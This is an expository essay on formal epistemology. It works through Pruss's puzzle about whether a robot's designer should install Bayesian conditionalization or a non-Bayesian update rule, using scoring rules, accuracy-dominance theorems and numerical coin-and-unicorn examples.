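# Should an artificial agent update its beliefs like a Bayesian or keep a built-in rule its designers never fully spelled out?

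## The robot example and the terms needed to discuss it

Bayesian updating is the standard account, in philosophy and much of statistics, of how a reasoner should change its degrees of belief in response to new evidence. The reasoner gives each claim a number between 0 and 1, and it uses a single formula to recalculate all the numbers when it learns something. Philosophers usually discuss the formula as advice for people, who didn't choose how their own minds work. A robot's designer can choose how the robot reasons, and the philosopher Alexander Pruss built a puzzle on that difference in *Natural reasoning vs. Bayesianism* (2024).

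Pruss asks readers to imagine designing a robot that finds its way intelligently around the world. They could make it a Bayesian or give it some other rule. Pruss argues, with a calculation about a coin toss and unicorns, that another rule might bring the robot closer to the truth on the questions that matter most, because the designer knows a great deal that the robot does not. The robot then becomes reflective and notices that it sometimes feels pulled towards inferences that do not fit Bayesian updating. It starts to suspect that it is a bad reasoner by nature, and perhaps tries to rewrite its own program.

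The story contains two questions:

- What update rule should the designer build into the robot?
- What should the robot do, once it is running and has noticed that its rule is not Bayesian?

The designer's question and the robot's question may have different answers, because the designer can use everything they know, while the robot may not even know whether its designer knew anything useful or was simply careless. So a designer could be right to install a non-Bayesian rule that the robot could reasonably want to get rid of. Pruss, who favours sticking with the reasoning natural to an agent, calls the robot's problem "a difficult epistemology question" and raises it about human beings too, with God or evolution in the designer's place.

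The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained good reasoning by designing an imaginary robot before Pruss's post did. His textbook *Probability Theory* (2003) is organised around this robot, whose designers may give its brain any rules they please. Jaynes wants the robot to meet three requirements. It should represent the plausibility of a claim by a real number. Its reasoning should run in the same direction as common sense, so that information which makes a claim more plausible makes the claim's denial less plausible. It should also be consistent, which means that two routes to a conclusion must give the same result, the robot must not ignore relevant evidence it has, and equivalent states of knowledge must lead it to equivalent plausibilities. Jaynes holds that exactly one set of rules meets these requirements, and in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* he identifies those rules as the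 equations of probability theory.

So Jaynes's requirements soon limit the builders' freedom. But they all concern how the robot handles the information it has. Jaynes does not consider a builder who knows more than the robot and wants to use that knowledge in designing the rule, which is where Pruss's puzzle starts. On the question the robot itself faces, Jaynes leans the other way from Pruss. He chose his requirements on the grounds that a rational person who discovered they were violating one "would wish to revise their thinking".

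### Credences and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms, which require that tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of how an agent can lose money when its credences in a proposition and its negation don't add up to 1. The agent has credence 0.75 in the proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05. Suppose the agent will pay $100 times its credence for a bet that returns $100 if it wins. It buys a bet on the proposition for $75 and a bet on the negation for $30. Exactly one of them pays out, so it has spent $105 to get back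 $100. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens.

The agent's credences before it takes in a piece of evidence are its prior, and those it has afterwards are its posterior. An update rule is a function from each piece of evidence the agent might receive to the credences it then adopts. For a coin toss, the rule needs an entry for heads and an entry for tails, even though the agent will only ever use one of them. (In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) the corresponding term is "updating plan".) Conditionalization is the Bayesian update rule. After learning E, the agent's new credence in any proposition X is its old credence in X given E:

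P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Here P is the prior, and P(E) must be greater than zero.

Pruss mentions a coin that might be double-headed. To add numbers to this example, suppose the robot has credence 0.1 that the coin has two heads and 0.9 that it is fair. Before the toss there are three possibilities: a double-headed coin that lands heads (0.1), a fair coin that lands heads (0.45) and a fair coin that lands tails (0.45). The robot's credence in heads is therefore 0.55. When the coin lands heads, the robot's credence that it is double-headed rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, which is 2/11, or about 0.18.

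The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the same calculation to beginners in another way. The robot drops its credence in tails to zero, then multiplies the two remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Before the toss, a fair coin landing heads was 4.5 times as probable as a double-headed coin landing heads, and it still is. Both possibilities include heads, so the robot has no reason to change that ratio when it learns that the coin landed heads.

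The formula applies only when the robot becomes certain of heads. If the robot glimpses the coin in bad light and ends up with credence 0.8 in heads, it needs Richard Jeffrey's extension of the rule. It takes the credence it would have in a double-headed coin given heads, and the credence it would have given tails, and averages them with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The result is about 0.15. Pruss's puzzle does not depend on this complication.

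### How to measure accuracy

When Pruss calls one update rule superior to another, he means that it leaves the robot with more accurate credences. A scoring rule measures how far an agent's credences are from the truth. The best-known one is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances for all the propositions in question. A credence of c adds (1 − c)² if the proposition is true and c² if it is false. Lower scores are therefore better, though philosophers often put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

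If the coin is in fact fair and lands heads, we can score the robot on just two propositions, "it landed heads" and "it is double-headed". Its old credences of 0.55 and 0.1 have squared errors of 0.2025 and 0.01, a total of 0.2125. Its updated credences of 1 and 0.18 have squared errors of 0 and about 0.033. Conditionalizing has made the robot much more accurate overall, even though its credence that the coin is double-headed moved away from the truth. Pruss opens by observing that a typical Bayesian update is mixed in this way.

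However, propositions don't have to count equally. If being right about whether the coin is double-headed matters ten times as much, conditionalizing does harm by raising the penalty from 0.3025 to about 0.331.

The Brier score keeps one important property under such weights, as long as they are all positive: it is strictly proper. Pruss (2026) explains propriety as a comparison that the agent makes by its own lights. Using its current credences to calculate expected scores, the agent finds that no other set of credences would do better. Strict propriety adds that every other set would do worse, and it must hold for every coherent set of credences an agent might have. For a single proposition the algebra is short. An agent with credence p expects a credence of x to cost

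p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

and the right-hand side is smallest when x equals p, and only then.

A penalty equal to the unsquared distance from the truth is not strictly proper. Under this penalty, an agent with credence 0.3 in rain expects a penalty of 0.42 if it keeps that credence and only 0.3 if it moves to a credence of 0. It would therefore expect to gain accuracy by becoming certain that it won't rain, without having looked outside. That is a strange thing for a measure of accuracy to reward, so most of the literature on the subject uses strictly proper scores.

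The requirement has critics. James Joyce defended it by arguing that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence, but Alan Hájek has disputed this argument. Ben Levinstein pointed out that a proposition's importance can also depend on how the world turns out. For example, a person's well-being matters much more to someone who meets and falls in love with them than it would if the two never met. If the weights vary between worlds in this way, the score is no longer strictly proper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Pruss's example needs only a fixed weight for each proposition.

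### Three meanings of "not Bayesian"

People call a reasoner "not Bayesian" for quite different reasons, and only one of them raises Pruss's puzzle.

Sometimes they mean that it has an unusual prior. A second robot might start with credence 0.3 that the coin is double-headed. After heads it moves to 0.46, where the original robot moved to 0.18. The two disagree, but both have conditionalized correctly. Jaynes illustrates how much a conclusion depends on what the reasoner already believes. A policeman hears a burglar alarm, sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery, and concludes that the man is a thief. If every policeman met such scenes several times a night, and the man always turned out to be innocent, the police would soon learn to ignore them.

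Conditionalization does not determine which prior an agent should start from. After seeing a hundred ravens, all of them black, an agent with one coherent prior may become more confident that the next will be black, while an agent with a different coherent prior may become less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, but objective Bayesians also require, roughly, that an agent spread its credences evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason to do otherwise.

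In *Epistemology, anthropocentrism and Natural Law*, Pruss (2015) located the differences between natural ways of reasoning mainly in prior credences. He imagined one kind of creature that flourishes by generalising eagerly, seeing three tigers and concluding that all tigers are dangerous, and another that does better by being cautious. He modelled the contrast as a difference in how much prior credence each gives to orderly patterns relative to disorder. Both creatures could be perfect Bayesians. In his 2024 robot example, the designer can instead change the update rule.

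Or people may mean that a reasoner only approximates conditionalization. Exact updating requires credences precise to any number of digits, a perfect fit between prior, evidence and posterior, and certainty of every logical truth. A commenter on Pruss's post remarked that people rarely do this outside textbook problems, if only because the maths is usually too hard. A robot with limited computing power might take a shortcut. It could imagine twenty coins drawn according to its prior, simulate tossing each one, discard those that land tails and count how many of the rest are double-headed. One run might give 1 in 10 and the next 3 in 12. The robot is trying to compute 2/11, and simulating more coins would tend to bring it closer. Its designer would regard the remaining gap as an error and would remove it if computing power were unlimited.

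Pruss has in mind a rule that departs from conditionalization on purpose. Suppose the designer knows that every coin the robot will ever handle is fair, doesn't tell the robot, and programs it to leave its credence that the coin is double-headed at 0.1 after seeing heads. More computing power would not move the robot towards 2/11, the credence conditionalization gives, because the rule isn't meant to approximate it. The robot's credences after heads are coherent, so checking coherence alone would not reveal the departure. If the coin is fair, the robot's penalty on the double-headed question is 0.01, compared with 0.033 for a conditionalizer. If the coin had two heads, the robot's penalty would be 0.81 and the conditionalizer's would be lower, at 0.67. The rule is a good one by the designer's distribution, meaning the probabilities the designer assigns using everything the designer knows.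 The robot's own distribution is different, since it gives probability 0.1 to the coin having two heads.

"On purpose" is meant loosely here. An agent's built-in rule is whatever update rule it has by design or training, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the rule evolved, nobody intended it. A departure from Bayesian updating counts as "on purpose" if the departure itself makes the agent more accurate, so that correcting it would make the agent less accurate.

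These cases can look alike to the robot. If its credence is 0.1 after seeing heads, it may have the designer's special rule, it may have run a small simulation that happened to come out at 1 in 10, or it may have conditionalized correctly from a prior of 1/19, which leads to exactly 0.1. To tell these apart, the robot has to know its credence before and after the toss, and whether the discrepancy persists when it sees more coins and has more time to calculate.

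## Why a Bayesian agent expects its own rule to be the most accurate

Before the toss, the robot can use its own credences to work out how accurate each update rule is likely to leave it. If it does, it will prefer conditionalization to every other rule, including the designer's rule of staying at 0.1 after heads. Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that the same is true of any coherent agent under certain conditions.

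Their theorem compares update rules by expected accuracy. For each way the world might be, the agent works out what evidence it would receive and uses a scoring rule to penalize any inaccuracy in the credences the update rule would then produce. It weights each penalty by its current credence that the world is that way, then adds them up to get the update rule's expected penalty. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, conditionalization has a lower expected penalty than any other update rule.

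An update rule has to give the same credences whenever the agent receives the same evidence. Without this restriction, the best rule would be to give credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Schoenfield (2017) calls this the truth rule in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*. The robot can't follow it, because heads from a fair coin looks just like heads from a double-headed one. The designer relied on a fact the robot doesn't know, but the designer's rule gives a fixed response to heads, so the robot can follow it and the theorem applies.

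### The proof

Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short version of the proof. Write P for the prior, E₁ to Eₙ for the pieces of evidence the agent might receive, and R(Eᵢ) for the credences that rule R gives after Eᵢ. Let S(c, w) be the penalty for having credences c in world w, where a world is one complete way things might be. (The coin example has three worlds.) Then

expected penalty of R = Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} P(w) × S(R(Eᵢ), w)

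The outer sum splits the expectation into parts, one for each piece of evidence. The rule's response to heads doesn't affect its score in worlds where the coin lands tails. So the agent can look for the best response to each outcome separately.

In the heads cell, for example, the weights P(w) add up to 0.55, the robot's credence in heads. Dividing each weight by 0.55 turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. This can't change which response is best, because it rescales every response's total by the same factor. The new weights, P(w)/P(heads), are the robot's credences conditional on heads.

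The robot now needs the credences with the lowest expected penalty, calculated using its credences conditional on heads. By strict propriety, those are the conditional credences themselves, so the best response to heads is to adopt them. The same argument applies to tails. Multiplying each cell's result by the cell's probability and adding the products gives the theorem.

A rule that departs from conditionalization in one cell therefore has lower expected accuracy there, and it can't make up the loss in another cell, where conditionalization is already the best response. The only exception is evidence to which the agent gives a prior credence of zero, because the agent's response to it doesn't affect expected accuracy.

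We can check this with the Brier score for the proposition that the coin is double-headed. If the robot adopts credence x after heads, the heads case adds 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.45x² to its expected penalty. If it adopts credence y after tails, the tails case adds 0.45y².

| Rule | Credence after heads | Credence after tails | Penalty from heads | Penalty from tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | 2/11 | 0 | 0.0818 | 0 | 0.0818 |
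| Designer's rule | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0855 | 0 | 0.0855 |
| Ignore the toss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0855 | 0.0045 | 0.0900 |

The designer's rule increases the robot's expected inaccuracy by 0.0037, which is the probability of heads, 0.55, times the squared distance between 0.1 and 2/11. Under the Brier score the increase always takes this form, so small departures from conditionalization add very little inaccuracy.

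If the question of the double-headed coin matters ten times as much, the gap is ten times as large and conditionalization still has the higher expected accuracy. Whatever fixed positive weights the robot gives its questions, it can't expect in advance that conditionalizing will make its beliefs less accurate overall.

The choice of scoring rule matters. Under the unsquared penalty, the robot would plan to become certain after seeing heads that the coin is fair, even though heads is evidence that it isn't.

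Peter Brown's practical argument for conditionalization, published in 1976, has almost the same proof as the accuracy argument but doesn't need strict propriety. Brown considered an agent that will have to choose an action after receiving its evidence. Given its present credences, the agent expects to choose at least as well by conditionalizing as by following any other rule. As Pettigrew explains in *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization*, Brown can assume that the agent will pick whichever action is best by its new credences. Nothing similar guarantees that credences will have the highest expected accuracy by their own standard, so the accuracy argument needs a scoring rule that ensures this.

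Greaves and Wallace's theorem is about plans, so it doesn't explain why a robot that has already seen heads should carry out its plan. Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb proposed an argument that does. The robot keeps its old weights but counts only the worlds its evidence leaves open, and the reasoning about the heads cell then favours conditionalization as before. Dmitri Gallow objected that someone who values only accuracy has no reason to stop counting the other worlds, since the reason to exclude them is respect for the evidence, not accuracy. Pettigrew replies in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* that such a person wants their credences to be accurate in the actual world, and they have learned from the evidence that those other worlds aren't actual.

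### When the robot can miss something

The proof assumes that the robot learns the coin landed heads in exactly the worlds where it did. Two conditions together guarantee this. Partitionality requires that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence be true in each world. Factivity requires the agent to be certain that whatever it learns is true. Schoenfield proves that an agent meets both conditions exactly when it is certain, for each proposition E it might learn, that it will learn E if and only if E is true.

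Many ordinary robots would fail this test. For example, a warehouse robot with a wet-floor sensor might have credence 0.4 that the floor ahead is wet and, independently, credence 0.75 that the sensor works. The sensor sends the message "the floor is wet" if it works and the floor is wet. Otherwise it sends nothing. The robot gets no signal that the sensor was silent, so when no message comes it learns nothing.

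Philosophers treat learning nothing as learning a tautology, which is true in every world, including those where the robot gets the message. The robot's two possible pieces of evidence therefore overlap, so they don't form a partition.

If the robot conditionalizes on a tautology, its credence that the floor is wet stays at 0.4. But silence is more likely when the floor is dry. The robot's prior assigns probability 0.1 to a wet floor with a silent sensor and 0.6 to a dry floor with a silent sensor. The robot would do better to plan on moving to 1/7, or about 0.14, whenever it learns nothing. This would reduce its expected penalty on the wet-floor question from the silent cases from 0.132 to 0.086.

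Schoenfield shows that the best rule in general is to conditionalize on the proposition that one learned E, where E is everything one learned. This differs from conditionalizing on E itself, even when the message arrives. The robot can infer that its sensor works from "I learned that the floor is wet", but it can infer nothing about the sensor from "the floor is wet" alone.

| What the robot learns | Conditionalizing on E: credence that the floor is wet, that the sensor works | Conditionalizing on "I learned E": credence that the floor is wet, that the sensor works |
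|---|---|---|
| The floor is wet | 1, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| Nothing | 0.40, 0.75 | 0.14, 0.64 |

To find the best response in each case, the robot must consider the worlds where it would use that response. It uses its response to silence only in worlds where it learns nothing. Greaves and Wallace group worlds by whether E is true, which gives the same groups only if the robot learns E in exactly the worlds where E is true. Schoenfield groups worlds by what the agent learns, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

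False alarms violate the other condition, factivity. Suppose the sensor also sends its message for 5% of dry floors. Conditionalizing on "the floor is wet" would make the robot certain of something that might be false. If it conditionalizes on having received the message, its credence that the floor is wet rises only to 0.3/0.33, or about 0.91.

One defense of ordinary conditionalization is that an agent's real evidence is something it couldn't miss. Schoenfield considers someone who turns on a radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without their learning it. Perhaps they really learn that the radio is reporting rain, but it could be reporting rain while they hear only static. Perhaps they learn about their own experience, but a listener can fail to notice that a reporter has a British accent, and small children seem to learn things about the world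 before they have any concept of an experience.

A robot's designer can avoid this problem more easily than the radio listener can, by having the robot record every reading, including the blanks, and conditionalize on the complete record. If the robot never misreads its record, the possible records form a partition and the two rules agree.

### Which rules are available?

If rational update rules are the ones that maximize expected accuracy, then Schoenfield's result implies that an agent that learns E must be certain that it learned E. Many philosophers reject this requirement. Externalists in this debate hold that an agent can't always know what its evidence is. They can deny the link between rationality and expected accuracy, or argue that Schoenfield's rule should have been excluded from the comparison.

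Aaron Bronfman suggested that an agent should consider only rules it can competently execute. An agent that sometimes learns something without realising it would then not have to follow Schoenfield's rule. Schoenfield replies that conditionalizing on "I learned E" is another operation on the evidence, so an ideal processor of information should be able to do it. She also points out that Bronfman's restriction doesn't lead back to ordinary conditionalization, because the best rule would depend on each agent's limitations. Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* accepts that externalists should abandon conditionalization and proposes another rule, which has the highest expected accuracy among those Gallow thinks an externalist should regard as available. It agrees with conditionalization when the evidence establishes what the agent's total evidence is.

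In 2025 Meehan and Zhang defended conditionalization while accepting that it isn't the most accurate rule in every learning situation. They argue that we can also judge a rule by its total expected accuracy across situations. They compare only rules with what they call global evidential constancy, which means, roughly, that a rule responds to the same evidence in the same way whatever the situation. Among these rules, conditionalization has the highest total.

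For example, suppose the warehouse robot might instead have a sensor that sends a message only when the floor is dry, and that this sensor also has a 0.75 chance of working. If this sensor is silent, Schoenfield's rule raises the credence in a wet floor to about 0.73, whereas it lowered it to 0.14 for the original sensor. A constant rule must give the same credence in both cases. Across the two cases, silence has a total weight of 0.5 on a wet floor and 0.75 on a dry floor, so the best single credence is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, which is the credence the robot started with.

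But a designer usually knows which sensor they installed, so they have little reason to make the robot's response to silence suit a different sensor as well. If the robot can't record its own silences, Schoenfield's rule therefore looks like the better choice for the designer.

### Beating a rule in every possible world

Expected accuracy depends on how probable the agent thinks each world is. Briggs and Pettigrew (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, use dominance instead. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible world, so the comparison doesn't require weighing the worlds by probability.

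Briggs and Pettigrew score the agent's prior and updated credences together. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 in rain, learns nothing, and moves to 0.8 anyway. Its two Brier penalties are 0.64 and 0.04 if it rains, and 0.04 and 0.64 if it stays dry, so the total is 0.68 in both cases. An agent with credence 0.5 at both times is more accurate whether or not it rains, because its total penalty is always 0.5.

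Their theorem extends this to agents that do receive evidence. If an agent's rule doesn't conditionalize its prior, some other combination of prior and rule has a lower total penalty in every world. The designer's rule for the coin is an example. The robot starts with credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 in the three worlds and has credence 0.1 in the double-headed coin after heads. Compare a robot that starts at 0.09, 0.456 and 0.454 and moves to 0.11 after heads, with both robots becoming certain of a fair coin after tails. Here are their total Brier penalties, adding up the squared errors for all three worlds:

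| What is true | Designer's combination | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Double-headed coin, heads | 2.8350 | 2.8264 |
| Fair coin, heads | 0.5350 | 0.5344 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.5150 | 0.5142 |

The alternative wins every time, though by very little. (It isn't Bayesian either, so something else dominates it in turn.)

Pettigrew distinguishes the dominance argument from the expectation argument by what each is used to criticise. Greaves and Wallace criticise an update rule from the point of view of the prior, while he and Briggs criticise the prior and the rule as a combination. In Briggs and Pettigrew's view, an agent that plans to violate conditionalization has conflicting attitudes, much like an agent whose credences in rain and no rain add up to more than 1. A later counterexample showed that one claim in their original theorem was false, so the argument needs a corrected theorem. Michael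 Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments for conditionalization leave out agents that can become certain of falsehoods, and Pettigrew (2020) then extended the dominance argument to cover them.

Pruss's designer can accept all of this and still install the rule. If the coin is fair and lands heads, the alternative in the table is more accurate than the designer's combination before the toss but less accurate afterwards, with a penalty of 0.0242 compared with 0.02. A designer who knows the coin is fair and cares only about what the robot believes after the toss wouldn't want to switch.

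### Whose expectation?

The theorem is about expected accuracy, so even an agent that meets every condition can become less accurate when it updates. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz once claimed in a talk that conditionalizing on a true proposition never makes an agent's credences less accurate overall, but when he tried to prove it, he found that it is false on popular measures of accuracy. If the robot's coin really is double-headed, for example, seeing heads raises the robot's credence in the truth from 0.1 to 0.18, but it also raises its credence in the false possibility "fair coin, heads" from 0.45 to 0.82. Its total Brier penalty over the three worlds therefore rises from 1.215 to about 1.339.

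The robot accepts this risk because it thinks a double-headed coin is unlikely. Every weight in Greaves and Wallace's proof comes from the agent's prior, which has to be coherent but not well informed. Two robots with credences of 0.9 and 0.001 that the coin is double-headed would both expect conditionalization to be the most accurate rule.

Unlike Pruss's robot, its designer knows that the coin is fair, and so gives the double-headed world a probability of 0 and the other two worlds 0.5 each. The designer expects a penalty of about 0.017 for a conditionalizing robot and 0.005 for a robot with the built-in rule on the question of whether the coin is double-headed. The robot calculated 0.082 and 0.086 for the same two rules, so it expects conditionalizing to be more accurate. Neither made an arithmetic mistake, and the theorem gives the designer no reason to replace their own probabilities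 with the robot's.

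## How a designer who knows more can write a better rule

In Pruss's main example, which combines a coin toss with unicorns, the robot ends up further from the truth by conditionalizing than it would have by ignoring the toss. Pruss gives no figures, but they are easy to supply.

Suppose the robot is about to see the toss of a coin it knows to be fair. It has credence 0.5 in heads and 0.1 in the existence of unicorns. It treats the two questions as independent, so its credence in "heads and unicorns" is 0.05. We score its credences in these three propositions with a weighted Brier rule, giving "heads" and "unicorns" a weight of 1 each and "heads and unicorns" a weight of 1000. The coin lands heads, and there are no unicorns.

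| | Heads | Unicorns | Heads and unicorns | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 + 0.01 + 2.5 = 2.76 |
| After conditionalizing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.01 + 10 = 10.01 |
| After the built-in rule | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 + 0.01 + 2.5 = 2.51 |

Conditionalizing makes the robot certain of heads, which is true, but also doubles its credence in "heads and unicorns", which is false and has almost all the weight. With the built-in rule, the robot accepts that the coin landed heads and keeps its credence in the conjunction unchanged.

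A commenter on Pruss's post didn't see the problem, since the robot's credence in unicorns never goes up. Pruss replied that the conjunction itself might be what matters. An agent's practical situation can make one proposition far more important than the others, even one as odd to care about as this. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that a practically rational agent will measure the expected loss from its credences with a strictly proper score, and that the right score depends on the decisions it expects to face. A robot that expects to make a thousand bets on "heads and unicorns", and only one on each of the other propositions, would have some reason to use weights like these.

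### The built-in rule leaves the robot incoherent

If the robot is certain of heads, it should have the same credence in "heads and unicorns" as in "unicorns exist", since one is true exactly when the other is. The built-in rule instead gives it a credence of 0.05 in "heads and unicorns" and 0.1 in "unicorns exist". This exposes the robot to a Dutch book. By its own credences, it is fair to pay $100 for a bet that returns $100 on heads, to pay $10 for a bet that returns $100 if unicorns exist, and to accept $5 for a bet that requires it to pay $100 if both are true. The robot has then spent $105 overall and can get back at most $100.

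It also pays a price in accuracy. The coherent credences 0.975, 0.07503 and 0.05003 have a lower penalty in all four possible worlds:

| What is true | Built-in rule | Coherent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no unicorns | 2.510 | 2.509 |
| Heads, unicorns | 903.310 | 903.299 |
| Tails, no unicorns | 3.510 | 3.459 |
| Tails, unicorns | 4.310 | 4.309 |

(The extra decimal places matter. Credences of 0.975, 0.075 and 0.05 would have a penalty of 903.356 in the second world, which is worse than the built-in rule.)

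We can see where the alternative comes from by treating the three credences as the coordinates of a point. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one. Heads without unicorns is (1, 0, 0), for example, and heads with unicorns is (1, 1, 1). Coherent credences are weighted averages of the four worlds, so they fill a solid whose corners are those worlds. If we stretch the third axis to account for its weight of 1000, the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the robot's point to the corner for the actual world.

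The built-in rule puts the robot just outside this solid. Moving the robot to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to all four corners, because the face it lands on is at right angles to the move and the whole solid lies on or beyond that face.

The general result is a dominance theorem for strictly proper scores that are also continuous, meaning that the penalty doesn't jump when a credence changes slightly. Under these scores, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible world, while coherent credences have no such rival. Joel Predd, Robert Seiringer, Elliott Lieb and colleagues proved the theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) for scores that add up a separate penalty for each proposition, as the Brier score does. Pruss extended it to scores that don't in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021).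 In his robot post, he uses the theorem to argue that some coherent rule must be even better than his incoherent one.

One might object that the coherent alternative ignores the evidence, since it leaves the robot only 97.5% sure of heads just after it watched the coin land heads. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised this kind of objection to dominance arguments in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an example in which an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every set of credences that dominates the agent's assigns heads something other than 0.7, so the agent would have to go against the known chance to get the guaranteed improvement.

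Pruss's robot can get a lower penalty than its built-in rule gives, whether or not unicorns exist, by keeping its credence in heads at 1 and setting the other two credences to 0.05005. Its penalty is then 2.508 if there are no unicorns and 903.307 if there are. The new credences would do worse if the coin had landed tails and unicorns existed, but the robot has already seen that it didn't land tails.

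Another difficulty, which Aaron Bronfman pointed out, is that the dominating credences depend on the score. If all three propositions had a weight of 1, credences of 0.983, 0.083 and 0.067 would be more accurate than the built-in rule's in every world. With the original weights, those credences have a penalty of about 4.5 when heads comes up and there are no unicorns, much worse than 2.51. So an agent that hasn't settled on a score might have no single alternative it should prefer. A designer who has already chosen the weights doesn't have this problem.

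The improvement the theorem guarantees can be tiny. Here it is about a thousandth of a point, whereas replacing conditionalization with the built-in rule saved 7.5 points. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the designer's information about unicorns, which is unrelated to the theorem.

### How much the designer has to know

Suppose the designer would have credence q in some proposition after receiving the robot's evidence. If the robot adopts credence x, the designer expects its Brier penalty to be

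q(1 − q) + (x − q)²

The same algebra shows that the Brier score is strictly proper, except that the expectation here uses the designer's credence. The first term reflects the designer's uncertainty, which no choice of x can reduce. The second is the squared distance between the robot's credence and the designer's. So the designer should expect a built-in rule to be more accurate about a given proposition than conditionalization exactly when the rule's output is closer to q than conditionalization's output is.

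In the unicorn example, the two rules differ only on "heads and unicorns". Conditionalizing gives 0.1 and the built-in rule gives 0.05, so the break-even point is halfway between them, at q = 0.075. The designer's expected saving from the built-in rule is

1000 × [(0.1 − q)² − (0.05 − q)²] = 7.5 − 100q

| Designer's credence in unicorns, given heads | Expected saving from the built-in rule |
|---|---|
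| 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.08 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.5 |

A credence of 0.05 that there are unicorns is enough for the designer to accept the rule, so they don't need to be close to certain that there are none. But a designer with a credence of 0.08 should reject the rule. They agree that 0.1 is too high, but 0.05 is further from their own credence.

The last row shows the robot's own view. Its credence in unicorns is 0.1, so after heads it expects a total penalty of 90.09 from conditionalizing and 92.59 from the built-in rule. It therefore prefers to conditionalize, as Greaves and Wallace's theorem implies it must.

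A designer has to choose the rule before the toss, so they must also consider how the robot will respond to tails. In general, for each piece of evidence, the designer finds the weighted squared distance between the rule's output and their own credences, then multiplies it by their probability of that evidence. They add up the results for each rule, and the rule with the smaller total is better. If both rules respond to tails by ruling out "heads and unicorns", the rules differ only after heads, and a designer who thinks the coin is fair can halve every figure in the table.

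Other strictly proper scores move the break-even point. According to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), the continuous strictly proper scores that add up penalties across propositions are exactly the additive Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence the agent gave to the correct answer. This puts the break-even point in the unicorn example at about 0.072, so a designer would rarely reach a different verdict on this rule by switching between the two scores.

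### Can't any update go wrong?

In response to Pruss's example, a commenter called IanS objected that almost any change in our credences takes us further from the truth in some possible world, so Bayesian updating's sometimes doing this is no reason to reject it.

This is right about a single coin toss. The penalties of 10.01 and 2.51 are for a world without unicorns. If unicorns do exist, the penalty is 810.81 for the conditionalizing robot and 903.31 for the robot with the built-in rule. It's easy to find rules that do well in one chosen world. A rule that always made the robot certain that the coin landed heads and that there are no unicorns would score perfectly in Pruss's example, but that alone wouldn't be a reason to recommend it.

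The built-in rule gains 7.5 points if there are no unicorns and loses 92.5 if there are, and the designer weighs both outcomes by how likely they think each one is. If they think unicorns have a 1% chance of existing, the expected gain is 0.99 × 7.5 − 0.01 × 92.5 = 6.5 points. Pruss accepts that a designer with no more information than the robot couldn't expect to improve on conditionalization.

### What the importance weights do

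Pruss also writes that a designer might be able to improve on the Bayesian rule "depending on what the prioritizations among the propositions are". If there are no unicorns, though, the built-in rule is more accurate than conditionalization after heads whatever positive weight we give the conjunction, not only with a weight of 1000. With a weight of 1 on all three propositions, the built-in rule's penalty is 0.0125 and conditionalization's is 0.02.

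The weight does matter when we compare conditionalizing with ignoring the toss. When all the weights are 1, conditionalizing reduces the penalty from 0.2625 to 0.02. It increases the total penalty only if the weight on "heads and unicorns" is more than about 33, because the extra error on that conjunction then outweighs the gain from learning that the coin landed heads. So weights matter when one rule is better on some propositions and worse on others. If the designer can set the robot's response to each proposition separately, they should aim for their own posterior on all of them, whatever the weights.

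Weights also could not help a designer who had only the robot's information. The weighted score is still strictly proper, so a larger weight only makes a departure from conditionalization look worse. By the robot's own probabilities, holding the conjunction at 0.05 after heads raises the expected penalty by 0.0025 with a weight of 1 and by 2.5 with a weight of 1000.

This depends on each proposition having the same weight in every world. Suppose that an error about "heads and unicorns" matters ten times as much if unicorns don't exist as it does if they do. After heads, a robot with credence 0.1 in unicorns would then minimize its expected penalty with a credence of 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 0.011. The robot would prefer this to conditionalizing, even without any extra information. Ben Levinstein concludes in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (2019) that the accuracy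 programme has no good way of handling such cases. If he is right, priorities alone could sometimes justify a non-Bayesian rule, but the justification would come from how much different errors matter, not from the designer's superior knowledge.

### The best prior for an environment

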